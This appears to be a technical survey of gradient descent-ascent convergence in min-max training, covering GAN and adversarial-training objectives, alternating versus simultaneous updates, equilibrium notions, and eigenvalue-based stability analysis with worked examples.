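# Does gradient descent-ascent converge in min-max training? Linear-system analysis, global guarantees and known failures

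## Min-max training problems and the two update rules

Training a machine-learning model usually means adjusting its parameters so that a single number, the loss, goes down. A min-max problem has two sets of parameters, x and y, and one function f(x, y) that they pull in opposite directions. The minimising player picks x to make f small, and the maximising player picks y to make f large:

min over x, max over y, of f(x, y).

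John von Neumann founded the theory of such problems in 1928, and economists and control engineers used them long before they appeared in machine learning. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest method for solving them. Each step moves x a little against the gradient of f with respect to x, and y a little along the gradient with respect to y. In ordinary gradient descent on one smooth loss, a small enough step lowers the loss wherever the gradient is not zero. GDA has no such guarantee of progress, because the x update tries to lower f while the y update tries to raise it. The pair (x, y) can converge, cycle or diverge, depending on f and the step sizes.

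### Two training problems

A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets a generator G, which turns random noise z into artificial samples, against a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data. In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the two networks one objective:

min over G, max over D, of E[log D(u)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

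where u is a real data point and E is an average over data or noise. Here x stands for the generator's weights and y for the discriminator's. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(u) / (p(u) + q(u)), where p is the density of the real data and q that of the generated samples. Substituting it back turns the objective into −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions coincide. A generator that always faced a perfect discriminator would therefore have a sensible loss to descend.

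Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence when the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the update acts directly on the generator's distribution q, in which the objective is convex. Real training updates the generator's weights instead, and they acknowledged that the proofs do not cover this case. Because the term log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat early in training, they also recommended having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The two networks then no longer optimise the same function, so theorems about min-max problems apply only to the original objective.

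Adversarial training has a different purpose. Small changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to train against the worst such change:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, u + δ, v) ],

where θ holds the classifier's weights, u is an input with correct label v, L is the usual loss, and S is the set of allowed perturbations δ, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. In the general notation x is θ, and y collects one perturbation for every training example. A low value of this objective is a guarantee that few allowed perturbations fool the classifier, provided that the inner maximum is the true one. In practice a short inner loop of ascent steps approximates it, and whatever that loop finds can only underestimate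 the worst case.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Write α for the step size of the minimising player and β for that of the maximising player. Both versions of GDA, as Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, set them out, begin with the same move:

x(k+1) = x(k) − α ∇ₓf(x(k), y(k)).

They differ in the point at which the maximising player evaluates its gradient:

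Sim-GDA: y(k+1) = y(k) + β ∇ᵧf(x(k), y(k))

Alt-GDA: y(k+1) = y(k) + β ∇ᵧf(x(k+1), y(k)).

For f = xy, starting at x = y = 1 with both step sizes set to 0.1, either rule moves x to 0.9. Sim-GDA then moves y to 1.1, while Alt-GDA, using the new x, moves it to 1.09. The squared distance to the equilibrium at the origin starts at 2 and becomes 2.02 under Sim-GDA and 1.998 under Alt-GDA. The difference is tiny after one step, but over thousands of steps Sim-GDA diverges while Alt-GDA stays bounded. GAN training usually alternates. The original GAN algorithm updated the discriminator first, k times for each generator step, with k = 1 in the experiments.

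The step-size ratio is r = β/α. A large r lets y adapt quickly while x barely moves, and with small steps it has nearly the same effect as taking r ascent steps for each descent step. What y is then adapting towards is a best response to x, and the loss that x faces against a best response is the primal function

Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

In the GAN, Φ is the Jensen-Shannon expression above; in adversarial training, it is the whole outer objective. If the best response y*(x) is unique and f is well behaved, the gradient of Φ at x equals ∇ₓf(x, y*(x)). GDA therefore approximately descends Φ when y is close to y*(x), but when y is far from it, x follows a gradient that may point in a different direction from ∇Φ(x).

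The method predates neural-network training by decades. Arrow and Hurwicz (1951), in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, studied a continuous-time version for solving constrained problems in economics, with one player setting activity levels and the other setting prices. They noted that the plain method oscillates when f is linear in both variables. To fix this, they raised the constraint functions to a power, which gives f some curvature, and proved that the activity levels converge from nearby starting positions. Uzawa's chapter *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, in Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa's *Studies in linear and non-linear programming* (1958), gave a discrete rule. Both players step from the same old point with the same step size, which is Sim-GDA with r = 1 plus a rule that keeps the variables nonnegative. Uzawa proved that for any starting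 point and any tolerance, some small enough step size brings the iterates within that tolerance of a solution and keeps them there. Lee and colleagues credit GDA to a later paper, Dem'yanov and Pevnyi's *Numerical methods for finding saddle points* (1972).

### Smoothness, curvature and the problem classes

Almost every theorem about GDA assumes that f is L-smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change faster than L times the distance moved:

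‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′.

The constant L limits the usable step size, to the order of 1/L. The opposite kind of bound is a minimum amount of curvature. A function g is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if it lies above each of its tangents by at least a quadratic:

g(z′) ≥ g(z) + ⟨∇g(z), z′ − z⟩ + (μ/2) ‖z′ − z‖².

When μ = 0, this is ordinary convexity, and g is (strongly) concave if −g is (strongly) convex. The condition number κ = L/μ compares the two bounds. For example, the function 50a² + b²/2 has L = 100, μ = 1 and κ = 100. A step short enough to be stable in the steep direction a makes slow progress in the shallow direction b, so convergence times grow with κ. In problems where only the maximising side has guaranteed curvature, μ and κ refer to that side. Lee and colleagues use finer measures, with one κ for each player and another for the strength of the coupling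 between them.

A weaker substitute for strong convexity is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality,

‖∇g(z)‖² ≥ 2μ (g(z) − min g).

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition makes every stationary point of g a global minimum, but it does not require g to be convex. For example, the nonconvex function z² + 3 sin² z satisfies it. For the maximising player, the condition is ‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ (Φ(x) − f(x, y)).

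Researchers classify min-max problems by how f curves in each variable while the other stays fixed. In names such as "nonconvex-concave", "nonconvex" means only that f need not be convex.

| Class | In x | In y | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly-convex-strongly-concave (SC-SC) | strongly convex | strongly concave | x²/2 + xy − y²/2 | exactly one Nash equilibrium |
| Convex-concave | convex | concave | xy | under mild conditions, min-max equals max-min |
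| NC-SC | nonconvex | strongly concave | −x² + 5xy − y² | unique best response, smooth Φ |
| NC-C | nonconvex | concave | y cos x, with y between −1 and 1 | Φ can have kinks (here Φ is the absolute value of cos x) |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave | nonconvex | nonconcave | sin(x + y) | a Nash equilibrium may not exist |

GANs and adversarial training with deep networks both belong in the last row of the table. The strongest theorems apply to the first two rows, so much of the theory consists of attempts to extend parts of those results to the rows below.

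### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a point (x*, y*) from which neither player can gain by moving alone:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

The local version requires the same condition only for small moves. It holds at any point where both gradients are zero, f curves strictly upward in x, and f curves strictly downward in y.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argued that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for most machine learning. It suits players who move at the same time, but in adversarial training one player commits to a classifier and the attacker responds to it, and a GAN has the same order. Outside the convex-concave class, the order can change the answer. With f = sin(x + y), whoever moves second can always reach their best possible value, so min-max gives 1 and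 max-min gives −1. This function has no Nash equilibrium, not even a local one.

The matching notion for ordered play is the Stackelberg equilibrium, at which y is a strict local best response and x strictly minimises Φ locally. Jin and colleagues call it a strict local minimax point; Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, call it a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. To state it in terms of second derivatives, let C be the matrix of second derivatives of f in x, B the matrix of mixed derivatives, and −A the matrix of second derivatives in y. A point is a Stackelberg equilibrium if both gradients vanish there and

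A is positive definite, and C + B A⁻¹ Bᵀ is positive definite.

A symmetric matrix is positive definite when all its eigenvalues are positive. The second matrix comes from maximizing f over y. With x and y measured from the equilibrium, f is approximately ½xᵀCx + xᵀBy − ½yᵀAy, up to a constant. Since A is positive definite, this has a unique maximum in y, at y = A⁻¹Bᵀx. Substituting this value gives ½xᵀ(C + B A⁻¹ Bᵀ)x, so the matrix in brackets is the curvature of Φ. The term B A⁻¹ Bᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so a Nash point with strict curvature (C and A both positive definite) is always also a Stackelberg point.

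The converse fails, as Jin and colleagues show with the quadratic f = −x² + 5xy − y². At the origin both gradients vanish, with C = −2, B = 5 and A = 2. If y stays at 0, then f = −x², so the minimising player can lower f by moving x in either direction, and the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But the maximising player's best response is y = 5x/2, which gives Φ(x) = 5.25x², and C + B A⁻¹ Bᵀ = −2 + 25/2 = 10.5 is positive. Moving x away from 0 therefore raises f once the maximising player has responded.

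Stackelberg points still pose a difficulty, because GDA may move away from one even if it starts there. Take f = 0.2xy − cos y with y between −2π and 2π. The globally best choice for the minimising player is x = 0, and the best responses to it are y = π and y = −π. But at (0, π) the gradient in x is 0.2π, so GDA does not stay at this solution.

### Four meanings of "converges"

GDA converges locally to an equilibrium if its iterates approach that equilibrium whenever training starts close enough to it. The usual proof replaces GDA near the equilibrium with a linear map and checks that the map's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) guarantees local convergence from within some distance δ of a Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem gives no value for δ, and a randomly initialised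 network may start much farther away.

Convergence from every starting point is a much stronger property than local convergence. Lee and colleagues proved it for both update rules on strongly-convex-strongly-concave (SC-SC) problems, with explicit rates. Earlier comparisons of the two rules used local rates, which apply only after enough iterations.

Other theorems concern the average of all the points visited so far, which can converge even when the points themselves do not. On f = xy, Alt-GDA with small fixed steps stays bounded without converging. Each update adds β x(k+1) to y, so the sum of the first K new x values is (y(K) − y(0))/β. Since y is bounded, so is this sum, and dividing it by K gives an average that tends to zero, the equilibrium value of x. Nemirovski and Yudin (1978), in *Cesari convergence of the gradient method of approximating saddle points*, treated averaged convergence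 for general convex-concave functions. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, cite a typical rate of on the order of 1/ε² iterations for GDA to find a point within ε of a saddle point, using decreasing step sizes that are equal for x and y. The proofs need convexity, because only convexity guarantees that f at an average of x values is no larger than the average of f at those values. This inequality is not guaranteed when x is the weights of a neural network.

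For NC-SC and NC-C problems the usual result is weaker still: GDA finds an approximate stationary point of Φ, meaning an x at which the gradient of Φ has length at most ε. When Φ has kinks, its gradient may not exist everywhere, so Lin and colleagues use a smoothed copy of Φ, the Moreau envelope, whose value at x is the minimum over w of Φ(w) + L‖w − x‖². If the envelope's gradient is small at x, then x is close to a point where Φ is nearly flat, in a sense that allows for kinks. Such a point need not be a minimum of Φ. Lin and colleagues guarantee only that some iterate qualifies, not necessarily the last, and their algorithm returns one drawn at random. y may also keep changing substantially after x is almost stationary, so, as they point out, their theorems are compatible with the known divergence of GDA on convex-concave problems. To obtain an approximate saddle point of such a problem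 without averaging, they propose two runs, one with a large r to find x and one with a small r to find y.

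## Exact calculations on bilinear and quadratic problems

When f is quadratic its gradient is linear, and GDA with constant steps does nothing but multiply the current point by one fixed matrix, over and over. The long run can then be calculated without any approximation. Take

f(x, y) = ½xᵀCx + xᵀBy − ½yᵀAy,

with its equilibrium at the origin. (If f also has linear terms and an equilibrium exists, shifting the variables removes them.) The gradients are Cx + By and Bᵀx − Ay, so Sim-GDA reads

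x(k+1) = (I − αC) x(k) − αB y(k)

y(k+1) = βBᵀ x(k) + (I − βA) y(k).

Stack x and y into one vector z and collect the coefficients into a matrix M. The rule becomes z(k+1) = M z(k), with the same M at every step, which is a linear time-invariant (LTI) system. Alt-GDA is an LTI system too. Its second line uses x(k+1), but x(k+1) is itself a linear function of x(k) and y(k), and substituting it gives

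y(k+1) = βBᵀ(I − αC) x(k) + (I − βA − αβBᵀB) y(k).

In both cases z(k) = Mᵏ z(0), and convergence depends only on what happens to the powers of M.

### What the spectral radius decides

Suppose first that M has a full set of eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, possibly complex. Any start is a combination c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, and each step multiplies the i-th term by λᵢ:

z(k) = c₁λ₁ᵏv₁ + … + cₙλₙᵏvₙ.

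If the spectral radius ρ is below 1, every term shrinks to zero and the iterates converge from every starting point. If ρ is above 1, some term grows without limit unless its coefficient is exactly zero. That coefficient is zero only for starting points in a lower-dimensional subspace, such as a line in the plane. A random initialisation has probability zero of landing there, so the iterates diverge from almost every starting point.

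Some matrices with repeated eigenvalues have too few eigenvectors for this expansion. A change of coordinates then puts M in a form built from Jordan blocks, which have λ on the diagonal and ones just above it. The k-th power of the block with rows (λ, 1) and (0, λ) has rows (λᵏ, kλᵏ⁻¹) and (0, λᵏ). Larger blocks produce higher powers of k. The convergence result for ρ < 1 still holds, because |λ|ᵏ shrinks faster than any power of k grows, and so does the divergence result for ρ > 1.

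When ρ = 1 and the eigenvalues of modulus 1 have a full set of eigenvectors, the iterates stay bounded. The component for an eigenvalue of exactly 1 stays constant, and the component for any other eigenvalue of modulus 1 keeps moving forever. If an eigenvalue of modulus 1 has a Jordan block larger than 1×1, no decay offsets the factor k, and the iterates diverge to infinity from almost every starting point.

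Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, quote a textbook theorem that the method converges from every starting point if and only if ρ < 1. For a problem with one x and one y, they also give a test that doesn't require computing eigenvalues. Both eigenvalues of M lie inside the unit circle exactly when its determinant is below 1 and the absolute value of its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is below 1 plus the determinant.

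### The bilinear problem f = xy

Here C and A are zero and B = 1. The Sim-GDA matrix has rows (1, −α) and (β, 1), and its eigenvalues solve (λ − 1)² + αβ = 0. Hence λ = 1 ± i√(αβ), and

ρ = √(1 + αβ),

which exceeds 1 for all positive step sizes. Both eigenvalues have this modulus, so there is no lucky subspace, and every start except the origin diverges. Direct substitution confirms it, because the cross terms cancel:

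x(k+1)²/α + y(k+1)²/β = (1 + αβ) (x(k)²/α + y(k)²/β).

With both steps at 0.1, each update turns the point by 5.7 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by √1.01, about 1.005. A full turn takes 63 steps and ends 37% farther out. ρ depends on the step sizes only through their product αβ, so changing their ratio r with the product fixed does not help. Small steps only delay the divergence, since the distance grows tenfold in roughly 4.6/(αβ) steps. Averaging the iterates recovers the equilibrium under Alt-GDA but fails here, because the iterates grow exponentially and dividing their sum by K cannot offset that growth. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that the averaged iterates diverge.

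Alt-GDA has the matrix with rows (1, −α) and (β, 1 − αβ). Its determinant is 1 and its trace is 2 − αβ, so the eigenvalues solve

λ² − (2 − αβ)λ + 1 = 0.

For αβ < 4 the roots are a complex-conjugate pair whose product is 1, so each has modulus 1. They are distinct, which guarantees a full set of eigenvectors. So ρ = 1, and the iterates neither converge nor escape. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found the quantity that holds them in place. With the minimising player moving first, it is

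x²/α + y²/β − xy,

which keeps its initial value forever. (Bailey and colleagues let the maximising player move first, which flips the sign of xy.) In the earlier example with steps of 0.1, its value is 19 both at the start, (1, 1), and at the next point, (0.9, 1.09). The curve on which it equals 19 is an ellipse, very nearly a circle, and the distance to the origin varies only between 1.345 and 1.414.

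The condition αβ < 4 must be strict because at αβ = 4 the eigenvalue −1 appears twice in a Jordan block, and the iterates can grow linearly. For example, with α = β = 2 and a start at (1, 0), the updates give x = 1, −3, 5, −7, .... The boundedness theorem of Bailey and colleagues includes this endpoint, but its bound on the iterates is vacuous there. Above 4 the eigenvalues are real with product 1, so one of them exceeds 1 in absolute value and Alt-GDA diverges exponentially.

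Continuous time explains the difference between the two rules. If both players take equal, infinitely small steps, then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. The derivative of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the flow runs in circles. Sim-GDA steps along the tangent to the circle and therefore always lands outside it. Alt-GDA amounts to a symplectic integrator, a type of scheme that numerical analysts use for planetary orbits because it preserves area. Bailey and colleagues illustrate this with a cat-shaped cloud of starting points and step sizes of 1/5. Alt-GDA keeps the cloud's area constant, while Sim-GDA multiplies it by 1 + αβ = 1.04 at every step, making it about 2.6 times as large after 24 steps.

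Each trajectory of Alt-GDA stays on an ellipse determined by its starting point. Several papers, including Zhang and Yu's, call these closed curves limit cycles, but in the strict sense a limit cycle attracts nearby trajectories, and these ellipses do not.

A general bilinear problem xᵀBy separates into independent copies of xy, one for each nonzero singular value σ of B, with αβσ² in place of αβ. As with xy, no constant step sizes make either rule converge, although Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, found time-varying schedules that do.

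### Adding curvature: f = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2

*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this function to compare the two rules when both can converge. The function is SC-SC with its equilibrium at the origin, but the coupling between the players is ten times as strong as the curvature.

Let both players use the same step η. The Sim-GDA matrix has rows (1 − η, −10η) and (10η, 1 − η), with eigenvalues 1 − η ± 10ηi. At η = 0.1 they are 0.9 ± i, so ρ = √(0.81 + 1) ≈ 1.345. The curvature pulls the point inward by a tenth, the coupling pushes it sideways by its whole distance from the origin, and the distance grows tenfold in eight steps. In general

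ρ² = (1 − η)² + 100η² = 1 − 2η + 101η².

ρ is below 1 only for η < 2/101, and it is smallest at η = 1/101, where ρ² = 100/101 and ρ ≈ 0.995. At that step size, shrinking the error by a factor of ten takes ln 10 / (−ln ρ) steps, or about 460. A formula in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) gives the same optimum from the eigenvalues. The vector field (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf) has the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−10, 1), whose eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i. The best step size is the real part of 1/(1 + 10i), which is 1/101. The closer such eigenvalues lie to the imaginary axis, the smaller the best step size and the closer ρ is to 1.

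For Alt-GDA, the update matrix has rows (1 − η, −10η) and (10η(1 − η), 1 − η − 100η²), and its determinant is (1 − η)². At η = 0.1 the rows are (0.9, −1) and (0.9, −0.1), the trace is 0.8 and the determinant is 0.81. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 0.8λ + 0.81 = 0, which gives about 0.4 ± 0.81i, so each has modulus √0.81 = 0.9. Reducing the error by a factor of ten now takes ln 10 / (−ln 0.9), or about 22 steps.

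As long as the eigenvalues of Alt-GDA are complex, ρ is the square root of the determinant, so ρ = 1 − η. The coupling does not affect this value, whereas in Sim-GDA it contributes the term 100η². At Sim-GDA's best step size, 1/101, Alt-GDA needs about 230 steps to reduce the error by a factor of ten, which makes it only twice as fast as Sim-GDA. The rest of its speedup comes from being able to take steps ten times as long.

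The eigenvalues stay complex until 100η² = 4(1 − η), at η ≈ 0.1810, where ρ reaches its minimum of about 0.819. Beyond that point they are real, and one of them falls to −1 at η = 2/11 ≈ 0.1818, where Alt-GDA stops converging. The step size that minimizes ρ is less than half a percent below this limit.

| Rule | Common step η | ρ | Steps per factor of ten, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-GDA | 0.1 | 1.345 | diverges |
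| Sim-GDA | 1/101 | 0.995 | about 460 |
| Alt-GDA | 1/101 | 0.990 | about 230 |
| Alt-GDA | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 22 |
| Alt-GDA | 0.1810 | 0.819 | about 12 |

One example cannot show how the gap grows with the condition number over a whole class of problems, which requires a different kind of proof. But Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering on a larger quadratic, with 100 variables on each side and a random coupling matrix, after tuning each method's step size.

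### Growth before decay

The norm ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. If ‖M‖ < 1, every step brings GDA closer to the equilibrium, so it converges. GDA can also converge when ‖M‖ ≥ 1, because M may stretch a vector in one direction but turn it toward another direction that M shrinks. For example, Alt-GDA with η = 0.1 on the quadratic above has ‖M‖ ≈ 1.53, so from some starting points the first step increases the distance to the equilibrium by about 53%, yet the method still converges at the rate 0.9ᵏ. Long-run behavior depends on ‖Mᵏ‖, which can be far smaller than ‖M‖ᵏ, and the k-th root of ‖Mᵏ‖ tends to ρ for every matrix.

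On the same function, Sim-GDA can reach the equilibrium exactly in two steps from any start if the players use different step sizes. The step sizes α ≈ 0.005 and β ≈ 1.995 are chosen so that α + β = 2 and αβ = 1/101. The trace and determinant of M are then both zero, so both eigenvalues are zero and M² = 0. From (1, 0), however, the first step goes to roughly (1, 20). This choice has little practical value because it requires exact knowledge of f, and two step sizes can set two eigenvalues but not the thousands that a larger problem has. Zhang and colleagues remark that separate step sizes do not improve the worst-case rate.

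What ρ hides is easiest to see in the matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). Both its eigenvalues are 0.9. It equals 0.9I + 10N, where N has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and since N² = 0 the binomial expansion of its k-th power stops after two terms:

Mᵏ = 0.9ᵏ I + 10k · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ N.

From the start (0, 1), the first coordinate rises to 10, 18 and 24.3 in the first three steps, peaks at 38.7 at steps 9 and 10, and falls back below 1 only at step 63. The first ten steps could be mistaken for divergence.

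For a matrix with a full set of eigenvectors there is a bound on this kind of growth. Put the eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix P and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ. Then M = PΛP⁻¹, all the inner factors in Mᵏ cancel, and

‖z(k)‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖P⁻¹‖ ρᵏ ‖z(0)‖.

The product ‖P‖‖P⁻¹‖ is the condition number of the eigenvectors. It can be as low as 1 when they are mutually perpendicular. M is then called normal, and no growth precedes the decay. Sim-GDA with equal steps is normal on both examples above. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (*Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, 2026) write the condition number for two eigenvectors of length 1 as √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), where c is the absolute value of their inner product. For Alt-GDA with η = 0.1 it is 1.80, which guarantees a tenfold reduction within 28 steps from any start, compared with the 22 that ρ alone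 suggests.

The bound can also be wildly pessimistic. Change the lower 0.9 in the matrix above to 0.9001, and the two eigenvectors become almost parallel, with a condition number near 200,000, although the actual growth is still about 39-fold. When the eigenvectors merge completely the bound is infinite. The Jordan form then supplies a replacement,

‖z(k)‖ ≤ c · kᵐ⁻¹ ρᵏ ‖z(0)‖ for k ≥ 1,

where m is the size of the largest block and c is a constant that depends on M.

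*Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023) describes the mechanism as interference between almost collinear eigenvectors. A small starting vector can be the sum of two very large components that nearly cancel. As the components shrink at different rates, they stop cancelling and their sum grows. The eigenvalues need not be close together for this to happen. Saiprasad and colleagues give a continuous-time example in which dx₁/dt = −x₁ + g x₂ and dx₂/dt = −2x₂. The decay rates are 1 and 2 whatever the coupling g, but from the start (0, 1) the first variable rises to g/4 before it decays, so increasing g can make the peak arbitrarily high.

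Tuning a method for the smallest ρ can cause such growth. *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms* (Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović, 2021) studies ordinary minimisation of quadratics with two momentum methods, Polyak's heavy ball and Nesterov's acceleration. At the parameters that give the best long-run rate, both methods have a repeated eigenvalue with too few eigenvectors. From the worst starting point, the error first rises to a peak, and its height and the time to reach it both grow like √κ. Plain gradient descent with a suitable step size has no such peak on strongly convex problems.

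Alt-GDA on the worked quadratic behaves the same way. At step size η ≈ 0.1810, its two eigenvalues merge at −0.819 in a Jordan block. From the worst starting point, the iterate grows more than sevenfold in five steps and takes 37 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial size. With η = 0.1, 28 steps are enough from any starting point. The step size η ≈ 0.1810 has the smaller ρ and is eventually faster, but η = 0.1 is the better choice for a run limited to 30 steps with no control over the starting point.

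### From quadratics to nonlinear training

These calculations are most conclusive as counterexamples. Constant-step GDA does not converge on xy, so no theorem can guarantee that it converges on all smooth convex-concave problems. Neural-network losses are more general, and any guarantee for them would need an extra assumption that excludes xy.

Convergence on a quadratic carries over less readily to nonlinear training, because M changes along the path and the calculation holds only close to an equilibrium. How close depends on transient growth as well as on ρ. If the linear approximation is good within a distance d of the equilibrium and M can enlarge the initial distance from equilibrium 39-fold, only starts within about d/39 are sure to remain where the approximation holds. For this reason, the local convergence bound of Li and colleagues includes the condition number of the eigenvectors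 as a factor. The same problem occurs in control engineering, where *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) warns that large transients can set off nonlinear instability or limit cycles in systems whose eigenvalues all look well damped. Gradient noise from small random batches of data may make the problem worse, since Saiprasad and colleagues show that repeated random perturbations make a stable non-normal system produce intermittent bursts.

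The borderline case ρ = 1 is the least useful for prediction. Suppose the bilinear problem gains a small curvature term, so that f = xy + ε(x² − y²)/2. For small steps, Alt-GDA then has ρ = 1 − ηε, so it converges if ε is positive and diverges if ε is negative, however small ε is. The perpetual cycling on xy therefore doesn't predict how a real GAN will behave, because terms missing from the bilinear model will lead to either convergence or divergence.

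GAN experiments match these calculations only loosely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that alternating updates reached good image quality in far fewer iterations than simultaneous ones, as the quadratic analysis suggests. But Li and colleagues obtained a satisfactory generator on the same data with simultaneous updates and equal steps of 0.001. This is consistent with the result for xy, because with steps of 0.001 and a coupling of strength 1, the distance to the equilibrium takes about 4.6 million steps to grow tenfold. A training run could end long before such an instability became visible.

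## Linearising a nonlinear problem near an equilibrium

Close to an equilibrium, a smooth function is almost quadratic, and one step of GDA almost multiplies the displacement from the equilibrium by a fixed matrix. The eigenvalue calculations for quadratics therefore also apply to nonlinear problems once training is close to the equilibrium. They determine which equilibria GDA can converge to, and with which step sizes.

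### The linear stability theorem

Write one step of a smooth update rule as z(k+1) = w(z(k)). A fixed point z* satisfies w(z*) = z*, and for GDA the fixed points are exactly the stationary points of f, where both gradients vanish. If J is the Jacobian of w at z*, then

w(z) − z* = J(z − z*) + remainder,

and the remainder becomes negligible compared with ‖z − z*‖ as z approaches z*. The linear stability theorem has three cases, depending on the spectral radius ρ of J:

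- If ρ < 1, GDA converges to z* from every start in some neighbourhood of z*.
- If ρ > 1, z* is unstable, and some starts arbitrarily close to it move away.
- If ρ = 1, the Jacobian does not settle the matter.

When ρ < 1, a single step may still increase the distance to z*, so the proof bounds the distance over blocks of k steps. Since the k-th root of ‖Jᵏ‖ tends to ρ as k grows, we can fix a k for which ‖Jᵏ‖ is at most 1/2. Close enough to z*, the remainders that build up over these k steps amount to less than a quarter of the starting distance. Each block then reduces the distance to at most three quarters of what it was, so the iterates converge to z*.

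When ρ = 1, the Jacobian does not determine whether GDA converges. For example, GDA has the same Jacobian at the origin for x⁴/4 − y²/2 and −x⁴/4 − y²/2, with an eigenvalue of 1 in the x direction. With small steps, it converges to the origin on the first function but moves away from it on the second, unless x starts at exactly 0.

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) strengthens the result for unstable points by proving that Sim-GDA with equal step sizes below 1/L converges to them only from a set of starting points with zero volume. The iterates that stay near an unstable point and converge to it lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Step sizes below 1/L make the update locally invertible, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into that surface. Sim-GDA therefore has probability zero of converging to an unstable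 point from a random initialisation, although it may not converge at all.

### The largest stable step

For Sim-GDA the Jacobian is J = I + αM, where M has the rows

(−C, −B) and (rBᵀ, −rA),

and C, B and −A hold the second derivatives of f at the equilibrium. (In the previous section M stood for the whole update matrix, which is now J.)

Fiez and Ratliff derived the largest stable step from the eigenvalues λ of −M. Each of them gives J an eigenvalue 1 − αλ, with

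|1 − αλ|² = 1 − 2α Re(λ) + α²|λ|².

This is below 1 exactly when 0 < α < 2 Re(λ)/|λ|². Every eigenvalue has to meet its own condition, so ρ < 1 exactly when

0 < α < min over λ of 2 Re(λ)/|λ|².

For f = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2 with r = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i and the step-size limit is 2/101, which matches the direct calculation. An eigenvalue λ at angle θ to the positive real axis gives a limit of 2 cos θ/|λ|, so stable steps must be small when the eigenvalues are large or lie near the imaginary axis.

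If any λ has a zero or negative real part, no positive step works for Sim-GDA. If every λ has a positive real part, every sufficiently small step works, and the stationary point *attracts* GDA at ratio r. For small steps, the same test applies to Alt-GDA, because its Jacobian differs from I + αM only by terms of order α². The exception is when the smallest real part is exactly zero, because those terms then determine whether Alt-GDA converges. Alt-GDA also has a different largest stable step, which is 2/11 in the example above.

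### Which points attract GDA

A Nash equilibrium with strict curvature attracts GDA at every ratio r. Daskalakis and Panageas proved this for r = 1, and Jin and colleagues extended it to all r. Rescaling y turns M into a matrix with the same eigenvalues and the rows (−C, −√r B) and (√r Bᵀ, −rA). Averaging this matrix with its transpose cancels the coupling terms and leaves only −C and −rA, which are negative definite. The real part of each eigenvalue of a matrix is at most the largest eigenvalue of that average, so all eigenvalues of M have negative real parts. The argument fails without strict curvature, as on f = xy, where the eigenvalues are purely imaginary.

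GDA can also converge to points that are not Nash equilibria. The example of Daskalakis and Panageas is

f = −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2.

At r = 1 the eigenvalues of −M are 0.2 and 0.55, so the origin attracts GDA. But f curves downward in x there, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. In an experiment with 10,000 random starts on a polynomial with five stationary points, GDA converged to a Nash equilibrium in 78% of the runs and to an attracting point that is not a Nash equilibrium in 19%. It did not converge in the other 3%.

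When x and y are single numbers, a short calculation covers every case. The matrix M has

trace M = −C − rA and det M = r(AC + B²),

and both its eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant positive. At a Stackelberg equilibrium the determinant is always positive, because it equals rA times C + B²/A, the curvature of Φ. That leaves the trace, which is negative when

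r > −C/A.

If f curves upward in x, then −C/A is negative and every ratio works. If f curves downward in x, the minimising player's own gradient pushes x away from the equilibrium, and only y's response brings it back. The larger −C is relative to A, the faster y must respond.

| f | Origin | Ratios at which it attracts GDA |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2 | strict Nash | all |
| xy | Nash, no curvature | none |
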